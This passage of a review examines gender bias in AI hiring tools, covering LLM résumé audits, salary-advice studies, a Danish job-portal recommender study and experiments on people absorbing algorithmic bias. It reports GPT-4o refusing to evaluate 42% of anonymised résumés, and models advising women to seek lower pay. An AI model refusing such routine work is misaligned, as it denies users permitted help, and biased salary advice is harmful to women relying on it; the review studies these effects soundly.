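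Women scored an average of 0.16 points higher than men, equivalent to one extra point for every sixth woman. The preference for women, divided by the typical variation in the differences between paired scores, was 0.26 for secretaries, 0.22 for doctors, 0.21 for finance managers and 0.17 for nurses. It was slightly smaller for managers than for secretaries, which is the direction that role congruity theory predicts, but women had an advantage over men in both jobs. The models also rated women as a better fit for Japanese workplace culture.

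The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models, rewrite American résumés, so the applicants' careers were not typically Japanese. This makes the Japanese setting somewhat less realistic, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between men and women, since both had the same text.

Two other audits contain traces of the usual stereotype. In the Indian advertisements, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose a man when the text mentioned supervision, and a woman when it mentioned empathy or motivating people. Keita and colleagues had five models read 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions, and suggest ten suitable jobs. The first suggestion was a management job 0.5 to 2 percentage points more often for the male version. However, the male versions could include phrases such as "senior manager" where the female ones had phrases such as "people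 manager", so the models may have been responding to the better title.

### Salary estimates and advice

Questions about pay usually produce the opposite bias. TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (July 2025) described two nearly identical requests to ChatGPT's o3 model, one from a female job applicant and one from a male applicant. The model suggested that the woman ask for $280,000 and the man for $400,000.

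This example is a single pair of answers from o3, which is not among the models in the study TNW reported on. That study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), asked each question 30 times because a model can give a different figure each time. The questions described junior and senior jobs in Denver in five fields, and in many cases the models suggested substantially lower salaries for women than for men. TNW reports that the gaps were widest in law and medicine and nearly absent in the social sciences.

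Sorokovikova and colleagues also gave the models two other tasks. Telling a model that it was a man or a woman hardly changed its score on a multiple-choice test. When the models marked a user's answers, every significant difference favoured women, and several models were more likely to accept an answer from a woman even when it was wrong. The study therefore found no bias, a bias towards women or a bias towards men, depending on the task.

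In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found a similar split using a single set of 120 résumés. They asked older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, separate questions about whether to hire each applicant, how qualified the applicant was, and how much to offer in pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men and rated women as more qualified, but most offered women less pay. The largest pay gap in any industry was 11 cents on the dollar, in one model's offers to consultants. Across all industries, that model's gap was under 3 cents.

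Keita and colleagues found gaps of a similar size. All five of their models estimated higher salaries for the male version of a résumé, by 1% to 2.8% on average. But the versions differed in wording as well as names, with the male ones using words such as "decisive" to describe the applicant and the female ones using words such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore ran a further experiment that varied names and wording separately, using 300 résumés and four models. They instructed the models to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with training in fairness.

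The masculine wording raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.9%. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of the eight, by 1.2% to 2%. Much of the pay gap therefore came from how the résumé described the applicant. A woman who describes herself as decisive could benefit from this, but if women and men tend to describe themselves differently, a model can give them different pay estimates without knowing their gender.

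In the most detailed study of salary advice, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (October 2026), Born, Curhan and Bowles sent 80,000 requests to four models. The candidates were equally qualified and differed only in their names and pronouns. All four models suggested a higher salary target for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Born and colleagues give an average of $5,820 but warn against relying on it, because it depends heavily on which models are included. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended requests, where users stated their gender, the gap was $2,408.

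The models also gave men a wider salary range to negotiate over. Born and colleagues take this to mean that men were encouraged to pursue a broader set of outcomes. The wider range could also result from the higher target, if a model sets its range as a percentage of the figure it starts from.

### What women and men are told to negotiate for

In the same study, the models ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate for. They ranked remote work, parental leave and flexible hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation help and severance pay higher for men. The difference was significant for every item except wellness programmes. In the open-ended round, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of working with clients were in advice to men.

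These differences follow the stereotype of men as breadwinners and women as caregivers. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more an item suggested caregiving, the higher the models tended to rank it for women relative to men (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

The candidates in this study had said nothing about children or working hours, so a careful adviser would have asked what they wanted instead of guessing from their gender. Such a guess would have some support, since good advice takes account of what a person wants, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite research in which women tended to prefer flexible jobs with shorter commutes. But a woman who wants to earn as much as possible gets worse advice if the model's recommendations are based on that pattern, and she is unlikely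 to notice because she never sees the list it would have given a man.

Asking for a lower salary might also protect a woman from the penalty for assertive behaviour, but nothing in the study indicates that this is why the models lowered their targets. Even if it were, their advice should have included the risk and left the decision to her.

Born and colleagues measured only the advice. Its effect on pay depends on whether women follow it, which is part of the wider problem of people adopting a system's bias.

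### Replies to different styles of writing

A model may also treat users differently because of how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) collected 427 real requests for help with work emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". They gave both versions to four models.

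Requests in the style associated with women, with phrases like "maybe we could", tended to produce replies that were less formal and easier to read, with shorter words. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or confidence. Adding a man's or a woman's name to the request made practically no difference, so the models were responding to the style itself, and a man who writes in that style would presumably get the same kind of reply.

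Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were copying the user. The complexity of each request accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. Van Koevering told Dunham that mirroring therefore explained "a third or less", but the test doesn't quite show this, because 34% is a share of the variation among all replies, not of the gap between the two styles. A second, more relevant test found that hedges and similar features carried over into the replies explained only part of the gap, and only for some measures.

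The rewriting may have changed what the requests asked for as well as their style. In one example, a request to "compose" an email became "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the new version offered to help and suggested a structure before giving a draft. That is a reasonable answer to someone who asked to work together, but the friendly opening makes the whole reply less formal. The rewritten requests were also full of features that are uncommon in real ones, such as tag questions like "isn't it?", which appeared in fewer than 1% of real sentences.

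It's also debatable whether the plainer replies were worse. Many people would rather receive a short, readable email than a formal one, but job applicants may be judged on how professional they sound. In a preliminary test, the researchers had an AI compare the replies, and it usually picked the replies to more direct requests as more authoritative and competent. A better test would have human managers judge the finished emails.

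### Why the direction changes

The same model often favours women in one study and men in another. Four models appear in more than one of the audits by Gao, Hoffstedde, Born and their colleagues, and the table shows whom each one favoured.

| Model | Inviting applicants to a phone interview | Scoring Japanese résumés | Suggesting a salary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Women | Men |
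| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No significant gap | Women | Men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | Not tested | Men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Women | No significant gap | Men |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the strongest preferences for women when it scored résumés and the largest gap in favour of men when it gave salary advice. The direction of a model's gender bias can therefore change with the task.

One plausible reason is that the two tasks draw on different patterns in the models' training text. Women earn less than men on average, and a model trained on text about real salaries may reproduce some of that gap when it has to suggest a salary. Choosing whom to interview doesn't require the same kind of estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the training text also contains many examples of employers preferring men.

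Safety training could explain why the models don't follow those examples. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers, partly to stop it from saying offensive or discriminatory things. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite the theory that this training overcorrects, so that a model goes from favouring men to favouring women. Developers have probably trained models to handle questions about whether to interview a woman, which look like tests for discrimination, whereas a request for salary advice looks like an ordinary question with a number for an answer.

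Gao and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. In their audit, models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black applicants more, and the only model that favoured men was also the only one that favoured White applicants. A single cause that affects both race and gender, such as safety training, would produce this pattern. They also suggest that GPT-5.4-mini shows no gap because its training methods are more mature.

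But none of these studies compared the same model before and after safety training, and models from different years also differ in size and training text. A before-and-after comparison would be a good test of the theory. If the theory is right, safety training should move a model's hiring decisions towards women and leave its salary advice mostly unchanged.

The prompt can affect hiring choices as much as the model does. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi instructed Llama 3.1 to answer as people with different personalities. It chose the woman for 11% of jobs when playing a disagreeable person and for more than 95% when playing someone very open to new experiences. An employer who tells a model to be a "tough" or "open-minded" recruiter could therefore unintentionally change whom it selects.

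Telling a model to be fair is less effective. In the Japanese study, an instruction to ignore names and gender completely had no significant effect on the overall preference for women. Gerszberg and colleagues tried adding a reminder about fairness and diversity and, separately, asking the models for reasons. Neither reliably reduced bias, though asking for reasons made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people. Keita and colleagues found that giving a model the role of a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the pay gap in seven of fifteen comparisons, widened it in two and made no significant difference in the other six.

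Removing names looks much more promising. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this, the preference for women almost disappeared. That result was almost inevitable, since the men's and women's résumés differed only in their names. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés in which a privacy marker had replaced the name.

Even without a name, a real résumé could contain clues to the applicant's gender, such as a women's college, a sports team or the choice of words. To learn whether removing names is enough, an employer would have to test the model on its own applicants, with the prompt it actually uses. Judging whether the model is fairer than the people it would replace also requires comparing it with recruiters who assessed the same candidates, as researchers have done at a Danish job portal.

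## Recruiters, an algorithm and the two combined at a Danish job portal

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, is one of the few places where researchers have compared human recruiters, an algorithm and the two together on real vacancies. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that recruiters working alone chose a more even mix of women and men than the algorithm did. The mix was most even when recruiters looked at the algorithm's suggestions and then searched for themselves. The first finding is fairly solid, but the second may only reflect which vacancies recruiters used the algorithm for.

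### How recruiters use the list

Companies pay Jobindex to find candidates. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually encourages 15 to 25 suitable people to apply. The search engine uses ordinary keywords and filters, such as location and education. In September 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender and removed names and photos from the search results, so recruiters now choose candidates without seeing either.

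In 2023 Jobindex added a recommender, a program that reads a vacancy and a CV together and predicts how well they match. It was trained on the replies of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so it could also have picked up any bias in whom they contacted. Recruiters see the program's top 100 candidates before they search and can use or skip the list.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695. On average, recruiters viewed 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per vacancy, or about 1.35 million contacts in total. About 15% of those contacted replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not reply.

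The skipped vacancies show what recruiters do alone, and the checked ones show what they do with the AI's help. The program never contacted candidates by itself, so the AI-only results are hypothetical. For each vacancy, the researchers counted how many candidates the recruiter had contacted and treated the same number of the program's top-ranked candidates as the AI's choice.

The study is part of a three-year partnership between Jobindex and the IT University of Copenhagen. *ITU-forskere hjælper jobportal med at gøre rekruttering mere fair* (Jensen, 2024) describes the partnership as an effort to rid the portal's technology of bias. Of the two researchers, only Kaya, who works at Jobindex, had access to the data.

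### Conditional demographic parity

Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by conditional demographic parity, which requires that women and men in some relevant group have the same chance of being chosen. They calculated a version of the selection-rate ratio:

ratio = P(chosen | woman, Q) / P(chosen | man, Q)

Q is the relevant group, ideally everyone who is qualified for the job. The ratio is the share of women in Q whom the recruiter or program chose, divided by the same share for men. A ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance of being chosen than men.

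The choice of Q can greatly change the ratio. Suppose a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, of whom 20 women and 180 men are qualified electricians. A recruiter looking for an electrician contacts 2 of the qualified women and 18 of the qualified men. If Q is the qualified electricians, both rates are 10% and the ratio is 1. If Q is the whole database, the rates are 0.2% for women and 1.8% for men, and the ratio is 0.11.

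For their main results, Kaya and Bogers set Q as every CV that was online that month. They acknowledge that this makes their measure the same as plain demographic parity, under which the top results should match the gender mix of all candidates, whatever job the recruiter is trying to fill. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters, lists demographic parity's failure to account for qualifications as a known limitation.

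A ratio below 1 at Jobindex does not prove bias, because it could reflect the kinds of jobs on offer. The ratios are more useful for comparing recruiters with the AI, if both were filling similar jobs.

### The 80% rule

Researchers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. This "four-fifths rule" comes from guidelines that American government agencies issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often as evidence of "adverse impact". Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people.

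Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal test of discrimination. American courts can require an employer to justify its methods because of a ratio below 0.8, but they don't always, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer.

One weakness of the rule is that it ignores the number of people involved. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67 at both firms, but the gap at the second could easily be due to chance. If that firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have seemed to disadvantage men.

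The rule may also be losing official backing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach conflicts with federal employment law, and the government's personnel office dropped them from its own hiring regulations the next month, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

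The rule has no legal force in Denmark in any case, and Kaya and Bogers use it only as an illustration.

### The ratios at each stage

Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for each of the 27 months and averaged them. They did this separately for the CVs that recruiters saw in a list of results (viewed), those they opened (clicked) and the people they contacted.

| Condition | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
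|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| AI alone (top picks) | – | – | 0.699 |
| Recruiter who checked the AI's list | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| – candidates from the AI's list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| – candidates from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

All the ratios are below 1. The ratio for the AI's full lists of 100 candidates was 0.642, lower than the ratio for its top picks, so women did somewhat better near the top of the lists than further down.

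Women made up 48% of the job seekers whose gender the researchers knew or could infer. If the searchable CVs had the same mix, these ratios would mean that women were about 39% of the AI's top picks, 43% of the people recruiters working alone contacted and 44% of those they contacted after checking the list. Recruiters working alone would thus choose about one more woman in every 27 people than the AI, and checking the list would add about one more in every 80.

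The results also show how arbitrary a cut-off of 0.8 can be. The ratios for recruiters working alone (0.813) and for their choices from the AI's list (0.791) are almost the same, but only the first passes the 80% rule.

### Recruiters compared with the AI

The finding that recruiters chose a more even mix than the AI is robust, because it also appears when both were filling the same jobs. On the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the AI's top picks and 0.854 among the people recruiters contacted, with the same number of candidates per vacancy.

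Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender may have inherited a bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. That is possible, but an ordinary keyword search, which doesn't learn from past choices, produced a similar imbalance. When recruiters searched alone, the CVs they viewed had a ratio of 0.687, about the same as the AI's top picks. Both imbalances may simply reflect the kinds of jobs on offer and how women and men describe their experience.

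Recruiters' advantage over the AI seems to have come from how they decided whom to contact. The ratio for contacts divided by the ratio for views is 0.813 / 0.687, or 1.18, so recruiters who had viewed a CV were about 18% more likely to contact the person if she was a woman than if he was a man. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters thinking hardest about the people they contact.

However, the rise in women's share from viewed to contacted could appear even if recruiters never favoured women. Suppose a recruiter views 200 CVs for an IT job, 40 of them from women, and contacts 20 people, including 4 women. For an office job, the recruiter views 50 CVs, 25 of them from women, and contacts 20 people, including 10 women. Within each job, women make up the same share of views and contacts. But across both jobs they make up 26% of views and 35% of contacts, because the recruiter viewed four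 times as many CVs for the IT job but contacted the same number of people. Comparing views with contacts job by job would show whether something similar happened at Jobindex.

If recruiters did favour women at this stage, it isn't clear how they did so with names, photos and gender hidden. They may have guessed gender from clues in the CVs, or the women they viewed may have been better qualified on average than the men.

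### Whether checking the list helped

Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". They report a gap of 0.063 between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it (p < 0.05), but their own averages, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches a different comparison, between candidates recruiters found by searching after checking the list and candidates they found by searching alone.

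A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to check the list. According to Kaya and Bogers, they often based this choice on how difficult the job seemed and which industry it was in. If recruiters tended to skip the list for jobs in male-dominated fields, the skipped vacancies would have a lower ratio even if the list had no effect.

The AI's own lists suggest that this happened. The program made a list for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter ignored it. Its full lists had a ratio of 0.642 across all vacancies and 0.659 on the checked ones, so the ratio on the skipped ones must have been about 0.61. For the AI's top picks, the ratio was 0.710 on checked vacancies and, by the same calculation, about 0.68 on skipped ones. The checked vacancies therefore had ratios 0.03 to 0.05 higher before any recruiter had chosen anyone. The gap of 0.041 that seemed to show the benefit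 of checking the list falls within that range.

Comparing recruiters with the AI's top picks on each set of vacancies partly corrects for the difference in jobs. The ratio was about 0.13 higher among recruiters' contacts than among the AI's top picks on the skipped vacancies, and 0.14 higher on the checked ones. The estimated effect of checking the list is therefore about 0.01, which is too small to support any conclusion. The correction is rough because it works backwards from averages and assumes that the AI's picks reflect the gender mix of suitable candidates equally well for both sets of vacancies.

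Recruiters who checked the list viewed a more even mix of men's and women's CVs than recruiters working alone (0.734 against 0.687), but they were no more inclined to choose the women among them. A woman whose CV they viewed was about 16% more likely than a man to hear from them, compared with 18% when recruiters worked alone. Any benefit must therefore have come from which CVs appeared on the screen, and those also depend on the job.

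As further evidence that the combination works, Kaya and Bogers cite a significant rise in the ratio on checked vacancies over the 27 months. They suggest that recruiters gradually learned the strengths and weaknesses of the AI's lists. But the ratio for the lists themselves also rose on these vacancies. Jobindex never retrained the program, and recruiters' learning can't have changed what it recommended, so the mix of CVs or jobs must have changed too.

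### How the combination could work

Checking the list could still help in a way this study can't isolate, most plausibly by giving recruiters ideas for their own searches. In earlier interviews, recruiters at Jobindex mentioned that a newcomer who doesn't know which keywords to use can miss suitable people (Kaya and Bogers, 2025, *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness*). The recommender compares whole texts, so its list could include someone with the right experience under an unexpected job title. A recruiter who notices that title can search for it and find similar candidates. If women and men tend to use different titles for similar work, these later searches would turn up more women.

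Recruiters might also notice that a list is mostly men or mostly women and try to balance it. This seems less likely when gender is hidden, though some CVs reveal it.

The ratio of 0.876 for the later searches may also be high simply because recruiters who have already picked the most obvious candidates from the AI's list have to look for different people afterwards. If the obvious candidates are more often men, the candidates found later will include more women, even if the recruiter contacts exactly the same people as without the list. It is therefore fairer to compare everyone contacted in each condition.

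The recruiters didn't just accept what the AI offered. Only about a quarter of their contacts came from its list, judging by how close the combined ratio of 0.854 is to the ratio for later searches. This independence may matter, because *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that a biased AI could sway people's hiring decisions even when they thought little of its advice. An employer whose recruiters contacted only people on the list might get a less even mix than Jobindex did.

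### Differences between jobs

Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within each of 87 job categories, using the CVs in that category as Q. This comes closer to comparing qualified people with one another. Women had a higher contact rate than men in 13 categories, and men had a higher rate in most of the others. The table shows eight of the twenty categories with the most uneven gender mix.

| Category | Majority of CVs | Ratio for contacts |
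|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | Women, 63.1% | 3.19 |
| Medical secretary | Women, 88.3% | 2.43 |
| Nurse and midwife | Women, 70.5% | 0.87 |
| Childcare | Women, 63.7% | 0.73 |
| Executive management and boards | Men, 75.3% | 1.39 |
| Carpenter and joiner | Men, 78.3% | 0.64 |
| Electrician | Men, 81.3% | 0.59 |
| Telecommunications and data communication | Men, 76.2% | 0.37 |

Most surprisingly, recruiters contacted women for top management at a rate 39% higher than men, although the stereotype of leaders as masculine would lead one to expect them to pass over women most often for these jobs. Hiding names may have helped, though it didn't have the same result for electricians. Companies may also have asked for more women at the top, or the women who listed themselves as executives may have had stronger CVs.

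Men had the higher rate in five of the ten categories with the largest share of women, including nursing and childcare. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may deliberately compensate for the shortage of men in those fields. If so, they should also contact more women in male-dominated fields, but they did so in only one of the ten most male-dominated categories, executive management. In the other nine, women's rate was less than 0.8 times men's.

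These figures don't prove bias against equally qualified women either. A program assigns CVs to categories based partly on which jobs people have responded to, so a woman who once showed interest in an electrician's job could be categorized as an electrician without being one. The paper also doesn't break the categories down by condition, so it's unclear whether checking the list still made a difference when recruiters were filling similar jobs.

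The imbalance doesn't seem to come from a few prejudiced recruiters, because differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio across vacancies. Contacting a more even mix of people didn't lower the share of positive replies; the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.067).

### Missing genders and unseen hires

Only 41% of job seekers had stated their gender. The researchers inferred it for another 36% from first names, using about 600,000 names of people who had stated their gender. In tests on people whose gender they knew, this method was almost always right when it assigned a gender.

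That leaves 23% whose gender remained unknown. Leaving them out would distort the ratios if, for example, women with unusual names were less likely to be chosen than other women. Kaya and Bogers repeated the analysis using only people who had stated their gender and found the same trends, so wrong guesses are unlikely to explain the results. But that check also excluded the people whose gender was unknown, so it can't show how they fared.

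The study also ends at the first contact, because Jobindex doesn't know whom companies hire. Any later bias against women would add to the bias at this stage. If recruiters contact women at 0.854 times men's rate, and the women they contact are then 0.9 times as likely as the men to get the job, women are hired at 0.77 times men's rate overall.

There is some reason to expect bias at a later stage of hiring. In the earlier interviews, Jobindex employees who dealt with clients reported that some companies did not want women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. A balanced list of contacts would not help those women much if the company then turned them down.

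### Which kind of fairness

Kaya and Bogers chose their measure after interviewing 40 people, including recruiters, job seekers and company representatives. Most described fairness as something closer to individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. One recruiter defined fairness as contacting anyone who has the qualifications, regardless of origin, age or gender.

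When the researchers asked how to judge a list of 20 candidates, several people wanted its gender mix to match that of the qualified candidates. One said that if 5 of 25 qualified people were women, it would be normal for one in five contacts to be a woman. Nearly half of the job seekers wanted a diverse list. Only one of the 40 fully supported equal quotas, and others worried that quotas would exclude qualified people.

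These ideas can conflict. In the example with 5 women among 25 qualified people, a list of 10 that matched the qualified group would have 2 women. An equal quota would require 5, and so would plain demographic parity if half the people in the whole database were women. A recruiter who contacted 2 women would therefore be fair by the first standard but badly biased by the others.

The main ratios at Jobindex therefore don't measure what most interviewees cared about. A better measure would compare women and men who were qualified for the same vacancy. Independent experts could decide who was qualified for a sample of vacancies, using CVs with names and other clues to gender removed. They would have to decide without relying on the recommender's scores or the recruiters' choices, since the study is trying to judge those.

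### What a randomised test would need

A randomised trial could test whether the list helps. Jobindex would show the list for a random half of its vacancies and hide it for the rest, so that both halves had a similar mix of jobs. This study included about 2,200 Jobindex vacancies a month, so a year-long trial could include around 26,000.

The researchers would have to compare all the vacancies with a list against all those without one, whether or not the recruiter looked at it, because comparing only the recruiters who looked would bring back the original problem. Including vacancies where the recruiter didn't look makes any effect appear smaller. Recruiters checked the list for 63% of vacancies in the study, so if checking it raised the ratio by 0.04, the two halves would differ by only about 0.025.

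A third group of vacancies could start with a list from an ordinary keyword search. If recruiters then chose a mix as even as the one they chose with the AI's list, the benefit would come from having any list to start from. A fourth group could test whether the order matters by showing recruiters the AI's list only after they had finished searching. The trial should also follow candidates through to interviews and job offers, which would require the companies to share their decisions.

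## Whether people take over an algorithm's bias

Kaya and Bogers could not show whether using the algorithm's list changed the recruiters' own judgement. If people keep an algorithm's bias even when they decide alone, the next algorithm trained on those decisions could pick it up. In experiments, skewed output can change people's judgements within minutes, and balanced output can change them in the other direction. It isn't known how long either effect lasts.

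### How the loop would work

The feedback claim has four steps:

1. A system produces skewed output, such as lower scores for women or pictures of managers who are nearly all men.
2. People who see the output start to judge women and men more as the system does.
3. Their decisions become records, such as a list of who got an interview.
4. Developers train the next system on those records.

Whether the bias grows depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the system's gender gap divided by the gap in the decisions it learned from. Let *w* be how far people move from their own gap towards the system's, from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they adopt it fully). After one round,

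new gap = old gap × (1 + w × (a − 1))

Suppose managers rate women 4 points below equally good men. A program that learns from them exaggerates the gap to 6 points, and managers who use it move halfway towards its ratings, so their own gap grows to 5. After another round it reaches 6.25. If the program had instead halved the gap it learned, the managers' gap would have shrunk to 3 points and then to 2.25. The loop therefore makes people more biased only if the system exaggerates their bias. Managers at the imaginary company described earlier could have become more or less biased, because weak proxies softened their bias and taking only the top scores exaggerated it.

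Some of these steps are known from real systems. Search engines and hiring models produce skewed output, and companies such as Amazon and Jobindex have trained programs on past decisions. The evidence for the second step, in which the output changes what people think, comes from experiments on paid online participants, not from workplaces.

### Search results for unfamiliar jobs

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested whether search results reflect a society's gender inequality, and then whether those results affect people. Research assistants searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Three months later they repeated this for 52 countries. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with greater gender inequality (a correlation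 of 0.47 the first time and 0.50 the second). The pictures were about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. Countries also differ in other ways, such as which websites exist in their languages, so inequality may not be what skews the results.

In the first experiment on people, 130 Americans looked at mock search results for four jobs that few of them knew, such as peruker (wig-maker). For some jobs 90% of the pictures showed men, and for others half did. Participants then saw photos of a man and a woman and chose one to hire for each job. They chose the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male pictures and 64% after the balanced ones, based on percentages calculated from the published test statistics.

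That is a large effect for one page of pictures, but it came from the balanced pages, not the mostly male ones. Participants already tended to picture these workers as men before they saw any results, and the mostly male pages barely changed that belief (p = .32). In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pictures did strengthen the belief, but pictures that were 70% women weakened it by about three times as much.

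The jobs were unfamiliar, so participants had little else to go on. Someone who sees mostly women making wigs can reasonably conclude that most wig-makers are women, and may choose on that basis when they have only two photos to compare. An employer who knows the job and has read the applicants' CVs should be harder to sway. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which image search results shifted people's beliefs about the share of women and men in occupations by only about 7%.

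### Younger women and older men

Pictures can also distort beliefs about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations. American census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

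They then had 459 Americans search Google for pictures, either of occupations or of unrelated things such as guitars, and estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Those who searched for unrelated things guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in occupations they thought of as mostly female. Among those who searched for occupations, the gap between the guesses of people who picked a woman's picture and people who picked a man's was 0.84 years wider than this 2.15-year gap. The pictures therefore seem to have added less than a year to an age gap that people already assumed.

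Even this estimate is uncertain, because participants chose which picture to use. Someone who already imagines librarians as young women may pick a picture of a young woman, and their existing belief would then look like an effect of the picture.

The paper's summary also states that searching for pictures amplifies bias in hiring preferences, but its main hiring result comes from people who had not searched for any occupations. They recommended a higher hiring age for jobs they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58 across 54 occupations). This correlation doesn't show that pictures changed whom they would hire.

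Guilbeault and colleagues also found that bias can pass from one AI output to the next without a person in between. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with men's or women's names. The women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. The same model then scored the résumés out of 100 and gave older applicants higher scores. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, a small gap that could matter near a cut-off. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. Real applicants also give a chatbot their own dates and jobs, so it has much less to invent.

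### When an AI exaggerates what it learned

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to building the whole loop. They had 50 people look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decide whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers did so 65% of the time. The bias grew from 3 points to 15, so *a* was about 5.

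Another 50 people then judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer each time, and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot looked at people's first answer for each group, given before they saw the network's. These answers were unbiased on average at the start, but by the last of six rounds 61% of them were "sad", about three-quarters of the way to the network's level. People had learned the bias and were not just copying the network's answer.

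Other people's answers did not have this effect. Participants changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI and only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers passed off the AI's answers as a person's, participants became biased, but less so, with 55% of their answers being "sad" by the last round. Both the AI's more slanted answers and people's readiness to believe an AI seem to have contributed to the bias.

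The network exaggerated the bias in its training answers because those answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias toward "sad", its own bias was 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group as sad. If nothing in a picture predicts the answer, always giving the more common answer is the most accurate strategy. A hiring program may therefore exaggerate bias most when managers' past verdicts were inconsistent. Vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts, and the lack-of-fit model predicts that managers are also most biased when criteria are vague.

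The experiment didn't complete a full loop, because nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers. The "snowball effect" in the paper's summary is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one. People also don't always shift so far towards an algorithm's answers. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. One of the algorithms they worked with overstated the figure by 25 points, but their own estimates rose by only 2. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the rise was 5 points.

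One of the experiments did involve gender. Glickman and Sharot had Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of these showed White men. In the experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's. The faces showed a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. Some participants then looked at the AI's pictures, while a control group looked at abstract patterns, and everyone chose again.

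| Share of choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men, saw AI pictures | 32% | 38% |
| White men, control group | 28% | 27% |
| All women, saw AI pictures | 46% | 42% |
| All women, control group | 51% | 52% |

The increase for White men was significantly larger than in the control group (p = .02), but it closed only about a tenth of the gap between people's first choices and the AI's 85%. Participants chose Black men slightly less often after seeing the pictures, so the increase did not extend to men in general. Participants judged who was likely to have the job, not who would be good at it. They answered both before and after seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

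### Following advice on the screen

People can follow a biased recommendation without becoming more biased themselves. Wilson and colleagues measured this kind of following in their résumé experiment. Their simulated AI was biased by race, and all the main candidates were men, so the results are only indirect evidence about gender. The researchers chose race because an earlier audit had found larger racial gaps than gender gaps.

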